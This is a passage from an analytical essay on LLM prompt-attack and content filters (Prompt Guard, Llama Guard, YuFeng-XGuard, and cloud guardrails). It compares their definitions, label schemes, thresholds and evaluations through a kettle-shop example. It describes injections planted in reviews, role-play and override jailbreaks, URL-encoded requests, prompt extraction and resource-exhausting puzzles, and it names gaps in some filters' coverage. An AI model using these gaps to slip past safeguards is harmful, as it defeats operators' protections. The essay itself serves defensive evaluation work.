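AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. The old filter was already good by this measure, with an AUC of 98.7%. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was low because the highest-scoring 1% of benign prompts set the threshold. If those prompts score very close to 1, the threshold must be even higher, and most attacks fall below it.

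In an earlier test, Prompt Guard 1 caught 97.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, but with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The two tests used different data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Prompt Guard 1 could find most jailbreaks if the operator accepted more false alarms.

The rise from 21.2% to 97.5% is a large practical improvement, but it can't be credited to the two-label scheme, because Meta also made other changes. It enlarged the training data, changed how the filter splits text into tokens so that stray spaces would be less likely to cause errors, and changed the loss function. The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and it usually penalises wrong labels. Meta added a penalty for benign examples with a strongly negative "energy", a number calculated from the classifier's raw outputs that roughly indicates how familiar an input is. This discourages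 the filter from learning the benign training examples too closely, which would make it less reliable on new ones.

Meta credits the jump in recall to the new loss function. This is plausible, but the published comparison changes the labels, data, tokens and loss all at once. Testing the labels fairly would require training a three-label filter with the new data, tokens and loss. The labels also don't determine performance by themselves. The smaller version uses the same two labels but did worse than the old filter on several languages, because Meta had no multilingual base model of that size to build on.

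The private test covers direct jailbreaks, so it can't measure what the filter lost when Meta dropped the injection label. AgentDojo is more relevant because its attacks arrive through tools. With each filter set so that it reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger new version prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 67.6% for the old filter. This result is encouraging, but the average doesn't separate planted text that openly overrides the agent's instructions from text that quietly adds a new one, and the new definition covers only the first kind.

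### Unsafe by subject

Llama Guard is a language model that checks conversations for unsafe content. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the fourth version, which has 12 billion parameters and can also check images that accompany text. The first line of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and for unsafe content a second line lists the categories violated. The 14 default categories include violent crimes, fraud and other non-violent crimes, defamation, privacy, hate and false information about elections.

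Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a copy of Meta's documentation for the previous version, attributes thirteen of the listed categories to a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta added another for the abuse of code interpreters, tools that run programs for the model. The operator can also use the probability of the first token as a score for how likely the content is to be unsafe.

This definition is based on content. Each category describes something an AI model should not create, so a request is unsafe if a full answer would belong in that category. The fake receipt is clearly fraud, even if the customer asks politely.

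"Unsafe" in this sense doesn't imply a hostile user. One default category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A customer who asks whether consumer law entitles them to a refund for the cracked lid could get an unsafe verdict, even though the worst outcome is bad advice. If the shop logged every unsafe prompt as an attack, it would record this customer as an attacker.

The list also changes between versions. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* lists 11 categories, none of which covers defamation, elections or code interpreters. A request for a leaflet with the wrong election date would fit a category in the later versions but not in *Llama Guard 2*. Operators can also rewrite the category descriptions, so two services that both run Llama Guard may have different definitions.

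The category for code interpreters covers only content that abuses the interpreter. This includes denial-of-service attacks, such as a program that ties up the machine it runs on. Hugging Face's *Description of S14*, a discussion of this category, gives the example of a request for a program that sends phishing e-mails. The category doesn't cover a logic puzzle that exhausts computation through the model's own reasoning tokens, because the puzzle doesn't involve the interpreter.

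### A policy the operator can edit

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba-AAIG, describes a filter with 28 default categories in nine groups. The categories overlap with Llama Guard's but add subjects such as academic cheating, unethical science and lock-picking. The team took the list from S-Eval, a safety benchmark.

The filter's first token names a category, and the probability of that token is the confidence score. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category:

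unsafe if s_c ≥ τ_c

Here s_c is the confidence that the text belongs to category c, and τ_c is the threshold for that category. Suppose the shop sets the threshold at 0.3 for economic crimes and 0.9 for legal advice. The filter then labels a message with a confidence of 0.45 unsafe if the category is economic crimes and safe if it is legal advice.

The operator can also add, widen or narrow categories without retraining the filter, by writing rules into its prompt. The shop could add a category for messages unrelated to kitchen goods, which would make the football poem a violation. It could also narrow the legal advice category so that customers can ask about refunds. Only the 8-billion-parameter version was built for this. To train it, the team had another model write rules that either kept or reversed the usual verdict on a text, so the filter had to follow the rule instead of its default.

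The filter follows new rules better than changes to old ones. In a test based on online shopping, it enforced newly added rules with 84% recall and 99% precision. When the rules widened or narrowed existing categories, recall was 89% but precision was only 65%, so about a third of its flags were wrong. If half the texts in that test broke the rules, the filter flagged about 48% of the allowed texts. An operator who narrows a category should therefore check that the filter has stopped blocking the requests that are now permitted.

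The team ran into differing definitions while preparing its training data. When it combined many public safety datasets and relabelled them under one policy, some texts changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. These conflicts affected about 10% of the data, and the team removed some of the conflicting texts.

Test scores also depend on definitions. The *YuFeng-XGuard* tests included Qwen3Guard, a filter with a loose and a strict setting. Switching its 8-billion-parameter version from loose to strict lowered the F1 score from 81.3% to 63.7% on the ToxicChat benchmark but raised it from 72.7% to 86.6% on S-Eval. Only the setting changed, so the two benchmarks probably have different thresholds for what counts as malicious. YuFeng-XGuard scored 92.5% on S-Eval and 71.1% on ToxicChat. Some of its advantage on S-Eval may come from using S-Eval's categories.

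### Commercial filters for prompt attacks

The large cloud companies sell filters for prompt attacks and for harmful content, usually in one product. Their prompt-attack filters target roughly the same attacks as Prompt Guard, but the definitions differ in important details.

Microsoft divides attacks by who supplies the text. For users' messages, its Prompt Shields have four classes of attack: trying to change the system's rules, inserting a fake conversation, role play, and using encoded text to get round the rules. Some of these are broad. For example, role play includes giving the system human qualities such as emotions, so telling an assistant that it must be tired arguably counts as an attack.

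For documents, Microsoft uses the same four classes and adds six, which mostly describe the purpose of the planted commands, such as fraud, malware, gathering information, and manipulating or "pushing specific information". The planted recommendation fits the last class well. Another class, Availability, covers commands that make the model unusable, block one of its capabilities or force it to give incorrect information. Vassilev and colleagues would call incorrect output an integrity violation, so an organization that counts attacks under both schemes would get different totals for availability.

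The operator may not see these classes. Microsoft's sample response has one "jailbreak" entry, with two true-or-false values for whether the filter detected an attack and whether it blocked the prompt. The shop would learn that a message was an attack, but not that it was a role play.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses familiar terms differently. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three types of attack and describes them all as user prompts. A jailbreak is meant to get harmful content past the model's safety training. A prompt injection is meant to override the developer's instructions. In AWS's example, a bank's customer tells the assistant to become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. Prompt leakage is meant to reveal the developer's instructions. Under the definitions in the earlier sections, the pizza request is a jailbreak.

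The AWS guide also shows that a filter can't identify an attack by wording alone. A developer might write that the model is a helpful banking assistant, and a user might write that it is a helpful chemistry expert. The sentences have almost the same form, but only the user's is an attack. AWS therefore requires developers to put tags around the user's text when they call a model directly. Without the tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks.

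AWS has moved in the opposite direction to Meta. Its main content filters treat "Prompt Attack" as a category alongside hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct (AWS overview). A stricter tier introduced in 2025 distinguishes jailbreaks from injections "on the backend" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). In June 2026, AWS split jailbreak, prompt injection and prompt leakage into separate checks that developers can run individually (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). These checks return numeric scores and block nothing themselves, so the developer decides how the application should act on each score.

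Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* defines prompt injection and jailbreaking separately, but Model Armor detects both with a single filter. The overview defines injection partly by its effect, as crafted commands that can make a model ignore its usual instructions, reveal sensitive information or do something its developer didn't intend. The operator chooses one of three confidence levels for this filter, and separate filters cover hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content.

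Google's filter checks each message alone and doesn't decode encoded text, so it may let through a harmful request written in URL encoding (the percent signs and digits in some web addresses). Under Microsoft's definition, by contrast, the use of encoding is suspicious in itself, and Microsoft's examples of an attack include a user who asks to talk only in URL encoding.

### Five prompts under seven definitions

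The table below applies each definition to five inputs the kettle shop might receive. In the first four, a customer tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and write a football poem, asks for a fake receipt, types a readable logic puzzle that uses thousands of reasoning tokens, or politely asks what the assistant's instructions are. The fifth is a review containing an instruction for AI assistants to recommend one kettle above all others.

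"Tested" means Meta published the filter's output for a similar prompt. "Example" means the developer's documentation describes this kind of prompt and gives the verdict. The other verdicts are inferred from the definitions, and nobody has confirmed them by running the filters. The rows for Microsoft, AWS and Google cover only their prompt-attack filters.

| Filter | Harmless override | Fake receipt | Exhausting puzzle | Polite request for instructions | Planted recommendation |
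|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Jailbreak (tested) | Benign | Benign | Benign | Injection (example) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Malicious (tested) | Benign | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Llama Guard 4 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| YuFeng-XGuard, default policy | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Probably safe | Safe |
| Microsoft | Attack (example) | No attack | No attack | Probably no attack | Attack |
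| AWS | Prompt injection (example) | No attack | No attack | Prompt leakage (example) | Probably no attack |
| Google | Attack | No attack | No attack | Unclear | Probably an attack |

Even the two tested verdicts come from shorter prompts than the football request. Meta ran the filters on a bare instruction to ignore earlier instructions, the easiest case to recognise.

None of the five prompts would be flagged by both Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4. An operator who runs both would catch the override and the fake receipt but miss the other three. Microsoft, AWS and Google also offer content filters that might catch the fake receipt. AWS, for example, has a misconduct category, though a polite request for one receipt is a mild case.

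A filter's verdict on the polite request can depend on its wording. Prompt Guard 1's example of a jailbreak also asks for the system prompt, but first tells the model to ignore earlier instructions. The polite request has no such override to detect. AWS avoids this dependence on wording by defining leakage by what the person wants to obtain, but it offers the check only in the stricter of its two tiers. Under Google's definition, the verdict depends on whether the shop's instructions count as sensitive information and whether a plain question can be a trick.

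The exhausting puzzle passes every filter in the table. None of the definitions mentions how much computation a prompt causes, and a typed puzzle contains no override, prohibited subject or planted command. If the puzzle were on the descaling page with an instruction to solve it first, Prompt Guard 1's injection label would apply, and Microsoft's Availability class might too if the puzzle left the customer without an answer. The filters would be responding to the planted instruction, so a page with an easy sum instead of the puzzle could get the same verdict.

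The planted recommendation is the hardest case to classify using a definition of "malicious". A review that says everyone should buy this kettle is an ordinary opinion, and the planted version differs mainly in being addressed to AI assistants. It also does much less harm than fraud or data theft. But a shop that sells hundreds of kettles may care more about this prompt than about any of the others, because it makes the assistant's advice worthless.

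Filters also depart from their written definitions because they learn from examples. Meta says prompts similar to known attacks reliably get the highest scores from Prompt Guard 2. The filter might therefore flag a customer who only quotes a well-known override phrase, and miss an override that uses unfamiliar wording.

Meta acknowledges that a prompt can be benign in one application and malicious in another, and advises developers to train the filter further on their own data. The shop could train it on examples that label planted recommendations as malicious. The filter would still output the word "malicious", but the shop's policy would now define it, and Meta's 97.5% would no longer describe how well the filter detects malicious prompts.

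## One malicious label or many attack classes

To train its filter to catch planted recommendations, the kettle shop could add them to the examples for the existing "malicious" label or create a second label for them. The choice affects how many examples the shop needs, where it sets its thresholds, and what its staff can learn from the logs.

### The case for one label

Attack classes overlap, so a prompt may have more than one correct label. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. It has 15 unsafe categories, including hate speech, cyberattacks and violations of an AI agent's rules. About 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to several categories. A filter that has to pick one class would get these partly wrong. Allowing several labels per prompt avoids most of the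 problem.

More labels also give annotators more to disagree about. Mo and colleagues had three commercial models label each conversation, and accepted the result only if all three agreed on the verdict and categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 conversations (38%), which people then had to settle. A single label would have avoided some of these disputes, but the published figure doesn't show how many because it combines disagreements over the verdict with disagreements over the category.

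A new class of attack may also have only a few dozen known examples. With one label, the filter can learn from thousands of examples of other attacks, which helps if the attacks have something in common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested this with a single-label detector, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a prompt. Fomin, who works for a security vendor, trained it on harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, extraction prompts and benign text. The table compares the detector's accuracy when the training data lacked only the tested dataset and when it lacked the whole class.

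| Class | One dataset left out | Whole class left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The detector found indirect injections about as well when trained without any of the three datasets devoted to them, so it must have learned something useful from other attacks. The jailbreak result is less convincing because several mixed datasets that contain jailbreaks apparently stayed in the training data. The detector did much worse on harmful requests when trained without their own examples. It would probably also do much worse on resource-exhausting prompts without their own examples, since a readable logic puzzle has little in common with an attempt to override instructions.

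The simplest argument for one label is that many services treat every flagged prompt the same way. If a service blocks them all, knowing the attack class doesn't change what happens to the user.

### The cost of each mistake

Blocking everything at one threshold makes less sense when some attacks do far more damage than others. The earlier rule for harmful requests extends to any attack. If C_FP is the cost of wrongly blocking a benign prompt and C_FN the cost of missing an attack, the service should block when the probability of an attack, p, satisfies

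p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The table applies this rule to three prompts with invented costs, counting a wrong block as 1.

| Suspected attack | Cost of a miss | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction that could trigger a refund | 100 | 0.01 |
| A role play that produces a football poem | 2 | 0.33 |
| A puzzle that a work budget would stop early | 0.1 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the work budget has already limited the damage, so blocking on suspicion is hardly ever worthwhile.

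Suppose a filter gives each of 1,000 prompts a 10% probability of being malicious. Half are possible refund attacks and half are possible football poems, and each half contains 50 real attacks and 450 benign prompts. A shop with one label has to treat them all alike. Blocking them all costs 900, and letting them all through costs 5,100. If the shop knows the classes, it can block the possible refund attacks at a cost of 450 and let the possible football poems through at a cost of 100. The total is 550, 39% less than the 900 that was the best result with one label.

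That saving depends on the filter assigning the right class. If it puts a share e of the prompts in the wrong half, whether or not they are attacks, the total cost becomes 550 + 4,900e. Above an error rate of about 7%, the shop would do better to ignore the classes and block everything, because mistaking a refund attack for a poem is so expensive that a few such mistakes cancel the saving.

The shop can reduce this risk by using the probability of every class instead of only the most likely one. It then blocks when

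Σ pₖCₖ > p_benign × C_FP,

where pₖ is the probability of attack class k and Cₖ is the cost of missing it. If a prompt has an 8% chance of being a football role play and a 2% chance of being a refund attack, the left side is 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.16, and the right side is 0.90. The shop should block the prompt, although the cheaper attack is four times as likely.

These thresholds apply to probabilities, but a filter's raw score usually isn't a probability. Suppose a filter was trained on data that was half malicious, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. In a service where one prompt in a thousand is malicious, a score of 0.5 means a probability of about 0.1%. The thresholds of 0.01 and 0.33 then correspond to raw scores of about 0.91 and 0.998. An operator who blocked prompts at a raw score of 0.01 would reject a huge number of legitimate ones. The rule also needs a realistic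 value for p, which is harder to estimate when attackers deliberately write harmless text to cause false positives.

### Failures that a pooled figure hides

Pooled recall, the share of all attacks that a filter catches, can be high even when the filter misses almost all of one class. The figures below are for an imaginary test with 1,000 attacks.

| Class | Attacks | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
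| Jailbreaks | 700 | 95% | 665 | 35 |
| Harmful requests | 250 | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| Exhausting prompts | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 87% | 870 | 130 |

Exhausting prompts make up 5% of the attacks but 35% of the misses. If the filter caught none of them, pooled recall would fall only from 87% to 86.5%, so a team monitoring this figure would hardly notice. Pooled recall also depends on which prompts attackers send. If exhausting prompts grew to 525 of the 1,000 attacks and the other two classes halved, it would drop to 48.5% even if the filter didn't change.

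Reporting results by class requires enough examples of each class. With only 50 resource-exhausting prompts, a measured recall of 10% is compatible with a true value from about 4% to 21%.

Real filters' performance varies by attack class at least as much as this imaginary one's. Fomin compared Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 with the detector described above. He set a strict threshold for the detector and tested it only on datasets it had not been trained on.

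| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Fomin's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Extraction prompts caught | 100% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard 3 would have a pooled recall of about 83% on a test with 80% harmful requests and 20% indirect injections. Reversing the proportions would lower it to 41%, and a vendor could honestly report either figure.

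Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on extraction prompts may be misleading. Every extraction prompt came with the same developer's instructions to protect a secret password, and no benign prompt did. Prompt Guard 2 may have flagged those instructions rather than the users' attempts to get the password. Another filter in the study also caught every extraction prompt but missed 92% of indirect injections.

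Other pooled measures can be just as misleading. The ensemble that Hassan and colleagues built had an F1 score of 0.757, but they calculated that a filter flagging every prompt would score 0.886 on the same test, because most of the test prompts were malicious. One rival filter scored 0.880 while flagging 73% of the benign prompts. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of benign prompts correctly passed, doesn't reward indiscriminate flagging. By that measure, Google's ShieldGemma scored highest, at 0.751, and the ensemble scored 0.675.

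A filter's performance can also vary widely within a content policy. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on prompts based on safety policies from eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 83.5% on cybersecurity, 65.9% on online communities and 5.3% on prompts based on the EU AI Act. The older Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8% on the EU AI Act prompts. A difference in definitions may explain part of Llama Guard 4's low score, because Llama Guard's default categories weren't written to enforce that law. The shop would still need to know about the low score before relying on the filter for that purpose.

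### False positives from several filters

Suppose the shop replaces its filter with five, one for each class, and blocks a prompt if any of them flags it. If each filter independently flags 1% of benign prompts, together they flag

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

In the earlier example of a service with 999,000 benign prompts a day, false alarms would rise from 9,990 to about 49,000 if the five filters made errors independently. Real filters are rarely independent, so the combined false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all five flagged the same benign prompts, to 5%, if no two ever flagged the same one.

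To keep the total false-positive rate near 1%, each independent filter could flag only about 0.2% of benign prompts. Such a strict limit can greatly reduce recall. When Fomin lowered the detector's false-positive rate from 3.0% to 0.4%, its recall fell from 55.6% to 20.4% for jailbreaks and from 54.1% to 11.5% for extraction prompts.

Very low false-alarm rates are also difficult to measure. At a rate of 0.2%, an operator who tests a filter on 200 benign prompts would expect less than one false alarm, which is far too few to set a threshold. Getting about 20 would take 10,000 prompts.

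Adding a second filter can still be worth the extra false positives if it catches attacks that the first one misses. In the test above, blocking every prompt that either Prompt Guard 2 or Llama Guard 3 flagged would have caught at least 97% of harmful requests, 48% of jailbreaks and 37% of indirect injections, while blocking at most 3.4% of benign prompts. That coverage is clearly better than either filter's alone, with only slightly more false positives than Llama Guard 3 produces by itself.

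One model can score each class, so several labels don't require several filters. The operator can choose the thresholds together to keep the total false positive rate at 1%, and can allow a larger share of the false positives for classes where a missed attack does more harm.

### Thresholds on real users' prompts

A false-positive rate measured on tidy test prompts may not hold in production. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreak detectors at the kind of threshold a service would use. It covered 12 jailbreak families and four small chat models, and the attackers did not try to adapt to the detectors.

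The MTK detector compares how a model processes a prompt with how it processes known benign and malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Setting the threshold on real prompts instead brought the rate back to about 5%, but average recall on Llama 2 fell from 97% to 57%.

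A 5% false-positive rate is high for a shop. At a target rate of 1%, no detector that uses a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though AUC for these detectors was as high as 0.962. AUC (also called AUROC) covers all thresholds, including many that no service would use.

Recall again varied widely around the average. With the 5% false-positive target, MTK on Llama 2 caught 94% of one family of jailbreaks and 11% of another, called SAA, which adds a string of unusual characters to the request. The missed SAA prompts scored just below the threshold, and lowering it enough to catch them all would have raised the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. All 12 families would normally share the label "jailbreak", so a report with one recall figure per class would not show this failure either.

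### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Even detailed figures can overstate a detector's performance if the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin tested the detector by cross-validation, which holds back part of each dataset for testing, and got an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held back each of the 18 datasets completely, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

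The likely reason is that datasets are easy to recognise. Several contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a filter can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. Fomin trained a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A filter could therefore learn to label e-mails formatted in a certain way as benign without learning much about attacks.

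More labels won't necessarily help with this, and might make it worse. If all the examples of a class come from one source, the filter can learn the source's style and still appear to recognise the class. Fomin's extraction prompts, which share instructions about a password, could easily cause this. The collection has no denial-of-service class, so its results don't show how well the detector would find exhausting prompts. A team that added such a class using only ReasoningBomb puzzles might get a filter that recognises ReasoningBomb's style and misses a puzzle from a book.

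A class can also be so broad that a detector's performance on it varies widely between datasets. The detector caught 90.8% of one set of harmful requests and 42.8% of another, neither of which was in its training data. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so even if an operator set a separate threshold for each class, it could be wrong for data from a new source.

### Whether attack types interfere with each other

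Mo and colleagues argue that a single model does worse because different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, an effect they call task interference. For example, an agent that deletes e-mails without permission has broken a rule even if the e-mails and the request contain nothing offensive.

To avoid it, RouteGuard uses a small specialist model for each of five groups of threats. A router, itself a language model, predicts which groups a conversation might belong to and sends it to the specialists for those groups. If the router predicts none, RouteGuard labels the conversation safe. Otherwise, RouteGuard reports every violation that any chosen specialist finds.

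The table compares the specialists with single models of the same size that Mo and colleagues trained on all the categories. Each figure is the average F1 score over the categories in a group.

| Group | Specialist, 0.6 billion parameters | Single model, 0.6 billion | Specialist, 8 billion | Single model, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7% | 80.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
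| Physical harm | 78.6% | 73.1% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Social risks | 70.7% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 74.2% |

The agent-safety specialist performs much better than the single model at both sizes. The differences are smaller elsewhere, and the single model performs better in one group at each size. Interference therefore seems to be a problem for agent safety, where the filter has to judge actions against rules, but the evidence that it affects ordinary harmful content is weak.

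Specialists made almost no difference to how well RouteGuard separated safe from unsafe conversations on familiar data. With a 4-billion-parameter router, it was correct 89.21% of the time, compared with 89.17% for the best single model, a difference of about two conversations in a test set of roughly 5,160. On two sources missing from the training data, RouteGuard's accuracy was 86.8%, while a single model of the router's size and type reached 83.1%. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 reached 84.8% and had nearly the same F1 score for unsafe conversations as RouteGuard, so a different base model closed much of the gap.

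*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, is sometimes relevant to the same argument, though its evidence is indirect. The researchers used ShieldGemma, a filter trained to recognise unsafe content, to look for prompt injections, and added to its prompt a rule against following instructions in retrieved data. The filter detected most attacks but also flagged many spam e-mails that contained no injection. The false-positive rate was 31.1% in tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

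The researchers suggest that ShieldGemma confused spam with the unsafe content it had learned to detect, and conclude that a filter needs to be trained specifically to find injections. That is plausible, but they didn't train such a filter, so they haven't shown that it would have fewer false positives. Another solution in their results was to ask Gemini itself to check for an injection. Without special training for the task, Gemini Pro flagged only 2% of the spam and Flash flagged none. Some of the spam may also well have been fraudulent. If so, ShieldGemma was right to flag those e-mails as harmful even though they contained no injection, and a single label can't express that distinction.

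Interference can also occur within one class. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference examples with prompts that resembled SAA attacks. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families. Separating jailbreaks from injections wouldn't prevent this, because all 12 families are jailbreaks. After adding examples of a new attack, an operator should retest the filter on the old attacks.

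### Designs between one label and many

A filter can learn several classes and still report one verdict. This keeps the application simple, and the operator can store the class scores for later audits. The shop's staff could then discover that most blocked reviews were planted recommendations, even though the software received only "malicious". However, learning the classes doesn't necessarily improve the verdict. When Fomin reweighted the training data to balance the attack categories, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 0.8 percentage points.

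Hassan and colleagues trained each of the nine small classifiers in their ensemble on its own dataset. For each prompt, the system picks five classifiers at random, adjusts their scores so that each one's best threshold becomes 0.5, and averages them. Averaging dilutes a specialized classifier's score. If the only classifier that detects an attack scores it 0.95 and the other four score it 0.20, the average is 0.35 and the prompt passes. Because the selection is random, the same prompt can also get a different result next time, so an attacker may succeed by resending it.

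RouteGuard has the opposite weakness. It reports a violation if any chosen specialist finds one, so a single specialist can catch an attack but also cause a false positive. The router limits false positives by leaving out specialists that seem irrelevant.

Hassan's team also tried a router, which replaced one of the randomly chosen classifiers with the one whose training data most resembled the prompt. With three classifiers, the F1 score was 0.772, a little higher than five random ones achieved, and the false-positive rate fell from 30.7% to 28.8%. The gain was much larger after they added a classifier for an unfamiliar set of jailbreaks. When the router chose a single classifier for each prompt, the F1 score on those jailbreaks rose from 0.70 to 0.92. But the new classifier had trained on other prompts from the same source, and Fomin's results suggest that recognising a source is easy,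 so the shop shouldn't expect the same improvement on new jailbreaks from elsewhere.

Specialists do make updates easier. Mo and colleagues added groups of threats one at a time, training a new specialist for each and leaving the old ones unchanged. Single models got worse at the old categories as they learned new ones. The comparison probably gives RouteGuard an advantage, because its router got sample data from every group at each step, while the single models apparently trained only on the newest group.

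A hierarchical filter first classifies each prompt as suspicious or not, then assigns a class only to the suspicious ones. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of benign prompts, and the second stage confirms 90% of those attacks and 20% of those benign prompts. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. The second stage can be large and slow because it processes few prompts, but it can't recover attacks the first stage missed. If the first stage catches only 10% of exhausting prompts, the whole filter can't catch more than 10% of them. RouteGuard has the same limitation, since no specialist checks a conversation that the router labels safe. With a small router, its verdicts were less accurate than a single small model's (86.3% against 87.4%).

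The operator can also supply the policy when the filter runs, and can then add an attack class by writing a new paragraph instead of building a new training set. But the filter's decisions then depend partly on how the policy is worded. Fomin gave the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model four different sets of instructions for detecting attacks.

| Instructions to the model | Indirect injections caught | Benign prompts flagged |
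|---|---|---|
| A basic request to label the prompt safe or unsafe | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| A request that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| A request with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| A request to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the class more than doubled recall and reduced false positives. This is good evidence that a specific policy can work better than a vague idea of "unsafe". The last version would be unusable for an e-mail assistant, because it flagged 91% of the benign e-mails in one dataset. None of the four gives the operator a score to adjust, so the operator can change the balance between recall and false positives only by rewriting the instructions. An operator should therefore test every edit to the policy as carefully as a new filter.

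### A fair test of label schemes

To find out whether several labels produce a better filter, researchers would have to change the labels and nothing else. They could train three versions of the same model on the same prompts. One would learn only "malicious" and "benign", another would choose a single class for each prompt, and the last could assign several classes. The comparison would need to hold several things fixed:

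- the base model, its size, the training method and the amount of training;
- the decision about which prompts are malicious, made by people before they assign any classes;
- the total false-positive rate, measured on the same real users' prompts;
- the test prompts, taken from sources that none of the versions trained on.

The researchers should also train a version with the same number of classes but assign attacks to them at random. If it did as well as the version with real classes, the benefit would come from having more outputs, not from what the labels mean. Repeating the training several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

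Comparisons of a single malicious label with several attack classes should report two results separately. Recall for each class at the same total false-positive rate would show whether the class labels help the filter find attacks. The total loss from the resulting decisions would show whether knowing the class helps the operator respond. A set of labels could easily help the operator respond without helping the filter find more attacks.

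None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison. When Meta reduced Prompt Guard's labels from three to two, it also changed the data and training method. Hassan and colleagues divided their classifiers by dataset, which doesn't correspond neatly to attack class. Mo and colleagues came closest by comparing RouteGuard's specialists with five models that had each learned every category, using a router in both cases. The general models were slightly better at identifying categories with a small router, and the specialists were better with a larger one. But every model learned the categories, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filter trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" would have done.

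A fair test would also need far more examples of the rare classes than most collections have. Reliably distinguishing a recall of 10% from one of 20% takes roughly 200 attacks for each filter, and those should include resource-exhausting prompts from several sources.
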